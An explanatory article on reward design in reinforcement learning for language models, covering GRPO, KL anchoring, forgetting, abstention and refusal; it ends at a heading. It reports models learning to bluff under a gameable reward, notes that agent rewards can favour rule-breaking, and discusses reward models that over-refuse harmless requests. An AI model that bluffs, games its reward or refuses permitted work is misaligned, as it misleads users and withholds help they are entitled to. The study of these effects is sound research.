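# Reward design in reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning of language models

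## From imitation to reward: how the training stage works

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, after which it responds like an assistant. Most developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a reward function gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

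Reward design is the choice of how to assign each response a numerical score. It influences, among other things, how readily the trained model admits that it doesn't know an answer and how readily it refuses a request. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. SFT and RL both change those probabilities, but they use different information.

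### What imitation optimises

An SFT dataset pairs prompts with answers that people or other models have written. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the policy. The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

SFT adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average of this quantity over the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), expresses SFT and RL in one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token of every example answer.

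The supervised fine-tuning objective scores only the example answers, not text that the model generates itself. Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the example answer is 1883. Training raises the probability of "1883" and lowers the combined probability of all other answers, because the total is fixed. But the loss does not measure whether "1884" is a better answer than "1650" or "I don't know".

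*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three practical weaknesses of imitation. Imitation treats an invented fact and an unlucky choice of synonym as errors of the same kind, and it pushes the model towards every example in the dataset, including the poor ones. A model trained only on other people's text can also degrade when it has to continue from its own. The paper's experiment on summaries of Reddit posts suggests that these weaknesses reduce quality considerably. Human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times larger. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

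### One reinforcement learning step

RL starts from the model's own output. The developer draws a batch of prompts, and for each prompt the current policy writes several responses. A reward model (a network that has learned from human comparisons) or a verifier (a program that checks the response against a known answer or a test) then scores them. The score usually covers the response as a whole. The training code turns each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response did than some baseline, and changes the parameters θ accordingly:

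Δθ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The slightly changed policy then generates responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

This update follows from the aim of raising the expected reward, Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to compute the gradient of this sum directly, but the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π turns the gradient into the average of r · ∇ log π over responses drawn from the policy, which a handful of samples can estimate. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a person, a network or a unit test. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response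 leaves the average unchanged, since ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy, and can make the estimate much less noisy.

Methods differ mainly in the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. For a group of n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

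Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

If two of eight responses to the question about the bridge are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, including tokens in a wrong response that had nothing to do with the error. If all eight responses earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts on a common scale but also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike.

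GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. PPO also clips the update to limit how far one batch can move the policy, and GRPO keeps this clipping. Other estimators, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, only subtract a mean. Under Dr. GRPO, the correct and wrong responses above would get +0.75 and −0.25, respectively.

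### The anchor to the starting model

Left to itself, this procedure would in the end move all probability onto whatever scores highest, including text that scores well only because the reward is faulty. The usual protection is a penalty on distance from the starting model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training seeks the policy that maximises

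E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The objective is still the standard starting point for theory, for instance in Tomihari (2026), *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*.

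The objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π⋆, multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective can be rewritten as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). Because the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, the objective reaches its maximum there. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute, so developers approximate π⋆ by sampling. Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, can train the policy directly on human preference data without a separate reward model.

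A small example shows how much depends on β. Suppose that on some prompt the starting model answers with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, and that declining earns 0.3 more reward. The formula then gives these probabilities of declining:

| β | Factor exp(0.3/β) | Probability of declining after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% |

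The same reward leaves one model almost where it started and makes another decline more than two thirds of the time. Reward and β affect the result only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt has no effect. The starting point also matters. If SFT had left a model that declined only 1% of the time, the reward gap of 0.3 with β = 0.1 would have raised that figure to 17%, not 69%. Readers therefore can't predict much about a trained model's behaviour from a published penalty or bonus unless they also know β and the starting model.

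The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, but real training stops earlier and uses only samples. A model that declines one time in ten will not decline at all in about 43% of groups of eight responses, and those groups provide no evidence about whether declining earns a higher reward.

Many developers also remove the anchor. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many GRPO implementations set β to zero, and Lambert reports the same of reasoning models. With β at zero, the ideal policy in the example would decline every time. The result of an actual run depends on where it begins, how large its steps are and when the developer stops it. The exact solution is still useful for seeing which way a reward pushes the policy, but for these models it is a poor guide to how far the policy will move.

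### From human preferences to mixed pipelines

The method predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents in Atari games and simulated robotics without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from their choices while the agent trained against that reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. The method was attractive because people can often recognise behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor specify.

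Researchers began to apply the idea to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation a year later. The method that became standard came from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO with a KL anchor on another 31,000. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The original GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RL, so that comparison reflects the combined effect of both, but the labellers also rated the models higher after RL than after SFT alone. OpenAI used nearly the same method for the first ChatGPT.

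For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests, which is a more objective target than human preference. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, an open recipe in which a short RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts followed training on roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the reasoning stage central. Its pipeline begins with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, followed by RL. A second round of SFT mixes reasoning with other material, and a second round of RL aims at helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the reasoning. Even so, RL took only about 5% as many processor hours as pretraining the underlying model, though that share has grown in newer models.

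By late 2026 the order of stages had loosened further. Lambert's November 2026 edition describes one popular design that starts with a shared round of SFT. The developer then trains separate specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and finally trains a single model to match the specialists on text that the single model writes. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten, while GLM-5 went through three stages of RL before that final step. Laboratories use different methods, and the developers of the leading closed models do not publish theirs in full. "After SFT" is therefore a simplification, because several different rewards may have shaped a current model, with further imitation in between, and it can be hard to trace a given habit of caution to any one of them.

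### Abstention and refusal

To reward caution sensibly, we need to distinguish abstention from refusal. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks knowledge or information, as with "I don't know". It refuses when it declines a request because fulfilling it might cause harm or break a policy. Papers often use "refusal" for both, and the wording of a response, such as "I can't help with that", may not show which one occurred.

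Ouyang and colleagues already encountered abstention and potentially harmful requests as separate problems in their work on InstructGPT. In one test of abstention, they instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain of the correct answer. The RL-trained models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, whereas the original GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Potentially harmful requests created a conflict between what the user wanted and what was safe. The team told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left the harder design decisions to later work.

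Abstaining and refusing need to be distinguished in the reward because they depend on different facts. Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right, which a developer can check against known answers, so it should abstain less as its knowledge improves. The decision to refuse depends on what someone could do with the response. Accuracy may make that response more dangerous, since correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than mistaken ones. A reward for correct answers rightly discourages abstention on questions the model can answer, but it also encourages the model to comply with the request about poison. A term that merely detects declining phrases gives the same reward for an honest "I don't know" as for refusing a harmless request.

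## What reinforcement learning changes in a fine-tuned model

How often a model abstains or refuses after RL depends partly on the reward and partly on the training method. RL trains the model on responses it has just written, which under almost any reward tends to keep the model fairly close to its starting point and make it more consistent. The reward determines which behaviour becomes more common. A developer who dislikes the result needs to know whether the reward or the sampling caused it, because changing a penalty will not remove an effect of the sampling.

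### Distance from the starting model

Training on a new task often damages older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open 3-billion-parameter model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL anchor. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older skills hardly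 moved under RL but fell under SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the team built a small image classifier that they could train many times. Its old task was to recognise items of clothing, and its new task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many labellings were correct. SFT had to copy one arbitrary choice among them, while RL could settle on any. Forgetting followed the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task. A single quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across networks trained with either method. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the curve in KL explained 71%.

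Two further tests suggest that RL does not itself protect a model from forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labelling lay closest to the starting network and used it for SFT, the network forgot less than under RL. In the other test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. On this account, forgetting depends on how far the trained model ends up from the starting model, and RL usually ends up close to it.

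The reason seems to be that the model learns from its own samples. In a comparison on the chemistry task, two methods sampled from the current model and two used fixed answers. In each pair, only one method also made wrong answers less likely. The model changed less and forgot less with both methods that used its own samples, so learning from wrong answers was not the deciding factor.

There is also a theoretical argument. Suppose a model p gives all the correct responses to a prompt a combined probability of c. Discard the wrong responses and rescale the rest, so that q(y) = p(y)/c for every correct y. Any other policy q′ that is always correct then satisfies

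KL(q′ ‖ p) = KL(q′ ‖ q) + log(1/c)

The first term on the right is never negative, so q is the closest policy to p that is always correct. Suppose the model produces one correct phrasing with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Rescaling the probabilities of the correct phrasings to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original model. An SFT dataset that always uses the second phrasing leads to an equally accurate model at a divergence of 2.30.

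Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest in KL to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof requires the representable policies to form a convex set, which those of a neural network generally do not. It also uses KL averaged over the new policy's responses, while the best predictor of forgetting was KL averaged over the starting model's responses. This difference may not matter much, because the two measures predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image experiment (0.93 and 0.96). The theorem explains why training tends to stay close to the starting model, but it does not guarantee that a full-sized model will do so.

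Later experiments confirm that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they support the KL explanation less strongly. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on general-knowledge questions gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on the others. GRPO gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the others. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. But across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

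One of their results fits the theory poorly. Models still forgot a great deal after SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which were collected once before training and are samples from exactly the distribution q above. This may be because the training used five answers per prompt for two epochs, a small sample of that distribution. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting.

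Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case in which the RL model kept its older skills better than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. They measured the divergence on the older tasks, not on the new one, so this does not directly contradict the earlier finding. They also examined the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the starting model used for the chemistry task. About 68% of these heads still played a part after RL, compared with 52% after SFT, though these figures come from one 3-billion-parameter model on one task. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that learning from fresh samples limits the loss of older skills, and weaker evidence that KL divergence measures that loss reliably.

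### Reliability and new abilities

The second effect of the method is concentration. A model that solves a problem in one try out of five has the ability but not the reliability, and RL can supply the latter. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures. Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

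pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 11%, and its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries, is 99.7%. If RL raises the first probability to 90% and lets the second fall to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 drops to 50%. The model is then more useful to someone who asks once, but less useful to someone who can check many attempts.

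In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) call this concentration of probability on already readily available solutions sharpening. They trace it partly to the reward. Under the ordinary objective, raising the success rate from 0 to 10% on a hard problem counts as much as raising it from 90% to 100% on an easy one, and the second is often much easier to achieve. They show that optimising pass@k with a KL anchor is equivalent to optimising the ordinary objective with each reward multiplied by k(1 − p⋆)ᵏ⁻¹, where p⋆ is the success rate that the ideal policy would reach on that prompt. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 when p⋆ is 10% and 0.004 when it is 90%. A developer can therefore reduce sharpening by changing the reward, without changing the algorithm.

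Researchers disagree about whether RL does anything more than sharpen. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR improved pass@k when k was small, but that the original model often did better with many tries. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also favour sharpening. In their experiment, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect reasoning mistakes planted in problems, and the probes became no more accurate over 13 checkpoints of training. But pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. The high starting figure shows that the model could already solve most of the problems, but pure sharpening would not produce the rise.

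Several 2026 papers argue that RL adds something the starting model lacked. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of the problems the starting model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable during training. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above its starting level, whereas updates on easier problems could lower it. This suggests that the loss of variety comes from training too long on problems the model can already solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL strengthens simple skills until the model can chain them into reasoning that it did not produce before. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined internal features and found 13 that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one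 by the end. It also found a larger core of features that training only amplified.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every string some probability, and a problem it solves once in a thousand tries will go unsolved in 256 tries about 77% of the time. Saying that the model could not solve a problem before reinforcement learning then means that it solved the problem too rarely for us to see. A February 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved.

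In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a behaviour can be before RL fails to pick it up. They rewarded models only for exactly reproducing a film line about life being like a box of chocolates. To control the line's starting probability, they left some models unmodified, gave others SFT that included the line, and trained a third group to suppress it. The probabilities below come from 10,000 samples per model.

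| Model | Unmodified: before RL | Unmodified: after RL | SFT on the target: before RL | SFT on the target: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |

Every model with the suppressed target stayed at zero. RL can reinforce only behaviours that the model samples. In a group of eight responses, a behaviour with a probability of 3.52% appears at least once about 25% of the time, compared with about 4% for one with a probability of 0.48%. Size did not help, since the largest model failed completely while a slightly smaller one succeeded.

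Clay and colleagues then tested a denser reward on a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem 3.9% of the time, and rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to just 10.2%. The denser reward, which gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, raised it to 92.2%, and the model combined steps into solutions unlike the one the researchers had used for SFT. This is good evidence that the sparse reward was the limit, not RL itself. However, the researchers designed the partial credit around the known solution to a single problem, which would be impractical for every question in a large training set. Even with the dense reward, the suppressed model scored 0% on the final answer, though it learned some of the steps.

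One test in the same paper nearly isolates the effect of RL from that of the reward by replacing the reward with random numbers. After this training on 100 mathematics prompts, an OLMo 3 model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following remained nearly intact. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after similar training. Clay and colleagues attribute both results to concentration, in which random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. In their account, the Qwen model improved because it already tended to reason correctly. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards instead spread out the OLMo model's probabilities and damaged its abilities in general. A rise in accuracy after RL is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

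### Lost abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that models lose their willingness to admit ignorance during RL, even if RL mostly leaves older skills alone. They used PPO to train four models, two of them already instruction-tuned, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

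A correct answer to an answerable problem scored 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored 0. For an unanswerable problem, only an abstention scored 1. The standard runs contained no problems that were unanswerable by design, so abstaining always scored 0. A model with even a 2% chance of being right would average 0.02 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. The reward therefore favors attempting an answer over abstaining, even though a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same.

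The team tested whether models abstain on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems written by people, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens live, and 246 competition problems that a model had made unanswerable and people had checked. After standard RL training, the models abstained on between 0 and 16% of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on the word problems. Abstention rates before RL were also low, averaging no more than about 20%, so RL removed a tendency that was already weak.

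To fix this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini produced these by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or contradictory, or removing the question. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the altered problems and found that about 87% were unanswerable. The table compares standard training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Abstention, word problems | Abstention, factual questions | Abstention, altered competition problems | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
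|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain, even on factual questions very different from their training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, when its average abstention rate jumped to about 90%. Abstention may have been another behaviour too rare to reinforce, though Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

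The largest accuracy losses, up to 10 points, occurred on the AMC 2023 test, which has only 40 problems. On the four larger tests, no model lost more than 5 points, and several results did not change. Accuracy fell further with higher proportions of unanswerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. None of the tests with answerable questions covered general facts, so the study could not have detected whether a model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions also abstains on many that it could answer.

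Since the algorithm was the same with and without the unanswerable problems, the reward and the data it scored must explain the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, isolate the role of the reward more tightly. In one of their tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. It can always earn a fixed reward by claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, which is a bluff when the conclusion does not follow. The honest alternative in that case is to say so and list everything that does follow, which earns a larger reward if a checker accepts the list.

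They compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, as often as the starting model's lists would have passed the checker. The checker rewarded the honest verdict more often as the model's lists improved, while the lottery's odds stayed fixed. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start of training, when they slightly favoured bluffing, and both were used with GRPO. In all four runs with the checker, the model first bluffed more and then recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68% to 85% of the relevant cases. In all four lottery runs, it ended up bluffing at least 80% of the time.

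Their rule of thumb also covers abstention. Let b be the reward for "I don't know", r the reward for a correct answer and p the model's accuracy when it answers. RL should favor attempting an answer when p·r is larger than b. In the standard runs of Shi and colleagues, b was zero, so RL favored attempts at any accuracy above zero. Penalties for wrong answers shift the balance toward abstention. The model apparently loses the behavior but keeps the underlying information. When honesty collapsed in one of the logic experiments, a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before RL could still recover the true verdict from the model's activations.

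### Refusal after training on verifiable tasks

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon by Cho, Song and colleagues, found that RLVR need not weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even though a verifier for mathematics or code gives no credit for refusing. The study compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics or programming, using about 1,400 harmful prompts from five collections. One classifier scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another labelled each response as harmful or not, which gives a rate of harmful compliance.

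On average, RLVR changed the harmfulness score by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and lowered the rate of harmful compliance by 3 percentage points. In two models that other developers had trained by SFT on worked reasoning examples, the harmfulness score rose by 0.83 and the rate of harmful compliance by 25 points.

The averages combine increases and decreases in harmful compliance. On the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's harmful compliance rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR, a difference well beyond sampling error. A mathematics model improved greatly, but it had complied with 63% of the same prompts before RL and so had plenty of room to improve. The increase is more relevant to a developer who starts from a reasonably cautious model.

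The comparison with SFT is also uneven. The SFT models were trained on different and much more demanding data, and their scores on a hard mathematics competition rose from 13% to 53% and 60%, while the corresponding RLVR model reached 17%. The RLVR model may have kept its refusals partly because it had changed less overall, and the study cannot show how RLVR would have affected refusal if it had produced equal gains. Chen and colleagues matched the two methods more closely. Their forgetting score, which barely changed in most RL runs, includes two sets of safety prompts but averages them with other skills, so a change in refusal could go unnoticed.

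Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. It applies the exact solution for an anchored policy to whole lines of reasoning, each with the weight w = exp(g/β), where g is that line's chance of success. If s is its safety, the average safety on a prompt changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both quantities taken over the starting model. When safe lines of reasoning are neither more nor less likely to succeed than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. The difficulty is that this formula treats each prompt separately. Harmful requests did not appear in the mathematics training at all, so any change in how the model handles them must come from parameters that all prompts share, and the formula leaves those out. The measurements therefore carry most of the weight.

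Those measurements, like nearly all controlled comparisons of these effects, come from small or medium-sized models. The models had 3 billion parameters in most of the forgetting experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, at most 8 billion in the abstention study, and 32 billion here. Frontier models go through longer RL with several rewards, and many are trained as agents, where a reward for finishing the task can also favour breaking rules. Their refusals may not survive equally well.

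The difference between abstention and refusal in these experiments probably reflects how often each occurred during training. Shi and colleagues invited the model to say "I don't know" on every training question, and the reward counted against it each time it did so on an answerable one. The models in the Amazon study rarely if ever had occasion to refuse during training, so there were few or no refusals to penalize. Refusal would presumably be less well preserved if the training set contained questions that the starting model sometimes refused, for instance in chemistry or computer security, because a verifier that looks only for the correct answer would score each refusal as a failure.

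## Where the reward comes from: preferences, graders and verifiers

Sources of reward differ in how they treat refusals. A verifier that checks only for the correct answer counts a refusal as a failure. An annotator comparing two responses may prefer a refusal, while users rarely give one a heart emoji. The author of a written rubric decides how it scores a refusal. The choice of source therefore affects how cautious a model becomes, even before anyone sets a penalty or a weight.

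### Reward models trained on preferences

Each comparison used to train a preference reward model consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices. It gives each response a strength of exp(r) and assumes that a response wins in proportion to its strength. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

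P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The last expression is the logistic function σ of the score difference. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r₊ − r₋) over all comparisons, where r₊ is the score of the preferred response and r₋ that of the other. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

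L = −average of log σ(r₊ − r₋)

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3.

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect this loss. If we add a number c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, it cancels in r₊ − r₋, so comparisons cannot determine it. A score of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response was better. GRPO is unaffected because it subtracts the mean score for each prompt. The unknown offset c(x) does matter if a developer discards every response below a fixed score, or compares the score with a fixed reward for abstaining.

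The difference in reward between two responses also reflects how many annotators agree, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of them prefer the response with the tidier layout, the best-fitting difference is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If only 60% prefer a safe response to one that gives a dangerous dose, because the rest miss the error, the difference is 0.4.

Vague instructions can turn this property into excessive caution. Suppose annotators must choose the safer response, but their guidelines do not define "unsafe". If 70% of them choose a polite refusal over a good answer about cleaning with bleach, that corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. With a KL anchor of β = 0.1, the ideal policy would refuse 98% of the time, even if the starting model refused only 1% of the time. The reward model may also extend the pattern to other harmless questions about chemicals. Clearer guidelines on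 which requests deserve a full answer would prevent this.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show how one-sided a reward model can become. They trained 54 reward models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. A third of the models learned from the helpfulness comparisons, a third from the harmlessness comparisons, and a third from both. The table shows how often each kind scored the better response higher. Its first two columns come from XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless requests that contain alarming words.

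| Training data | XSTest, refusing is right | XSTest, answering is right | Average of 17 helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% | 44% |
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Both | 86% | 64% | 50% |

The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher on nearly every prompt, including 94% of the harmless ones. The helpfulness-only models did worse on four tests that pair a correct response with a polished one that misses the point. They chose the correct response only 21% to 41% of the time, which is below chance, while the harmlessness-only models chose it 64% to 74% of the time.

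Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere when models are trained on both. On a refusal test made up of dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models were 96% accurate and the joint models 42%. On helpfulness tests, the joint models trailed the helpfulness-only models by one point. But a model that always favours refusing would score 100% on any test where refusing is always right. Averaged over the two halves of XSTest, the single-goal models score 52% and 51%, about chance, and the joint models score 75%. By this measure, only the joint models distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

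The interference may also shrink as models get larger. On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF, joint models in the SmolLM2 family trailed the single-goal models by about 6 points at 135 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family did not show this trend, and the study included no models close to the size of current reward models. Meta avoided the problem in Llama 2 by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

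To locate the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova set to zero the output of the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered safety scores by 12 points and slightly improved helpfulness. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered helpfulness scores by 7 points and raised safety scores by about 5. They infer that each group of neurons suppresses the opposite goal. A simpler possibility is that damaging any model trained on only one goal moves its choices towards chance, which lowers its high scores and raises its low ones. Consistent with this, scores clustered closer to zero after the neurons were switched off.

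Two experiments on the joint models give better evidence of a conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons unique to either group lowered them by at most 1.2. The shared group is about twice as large as either unique group, which explains only part of that difference. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-goal models into the joint ones. On safety tests, activity from the two single-goal models usually moved accuracy in opposite directions. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tests, so the conflict seems to concern mainly the decision to refuse.

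### Over-optimisation

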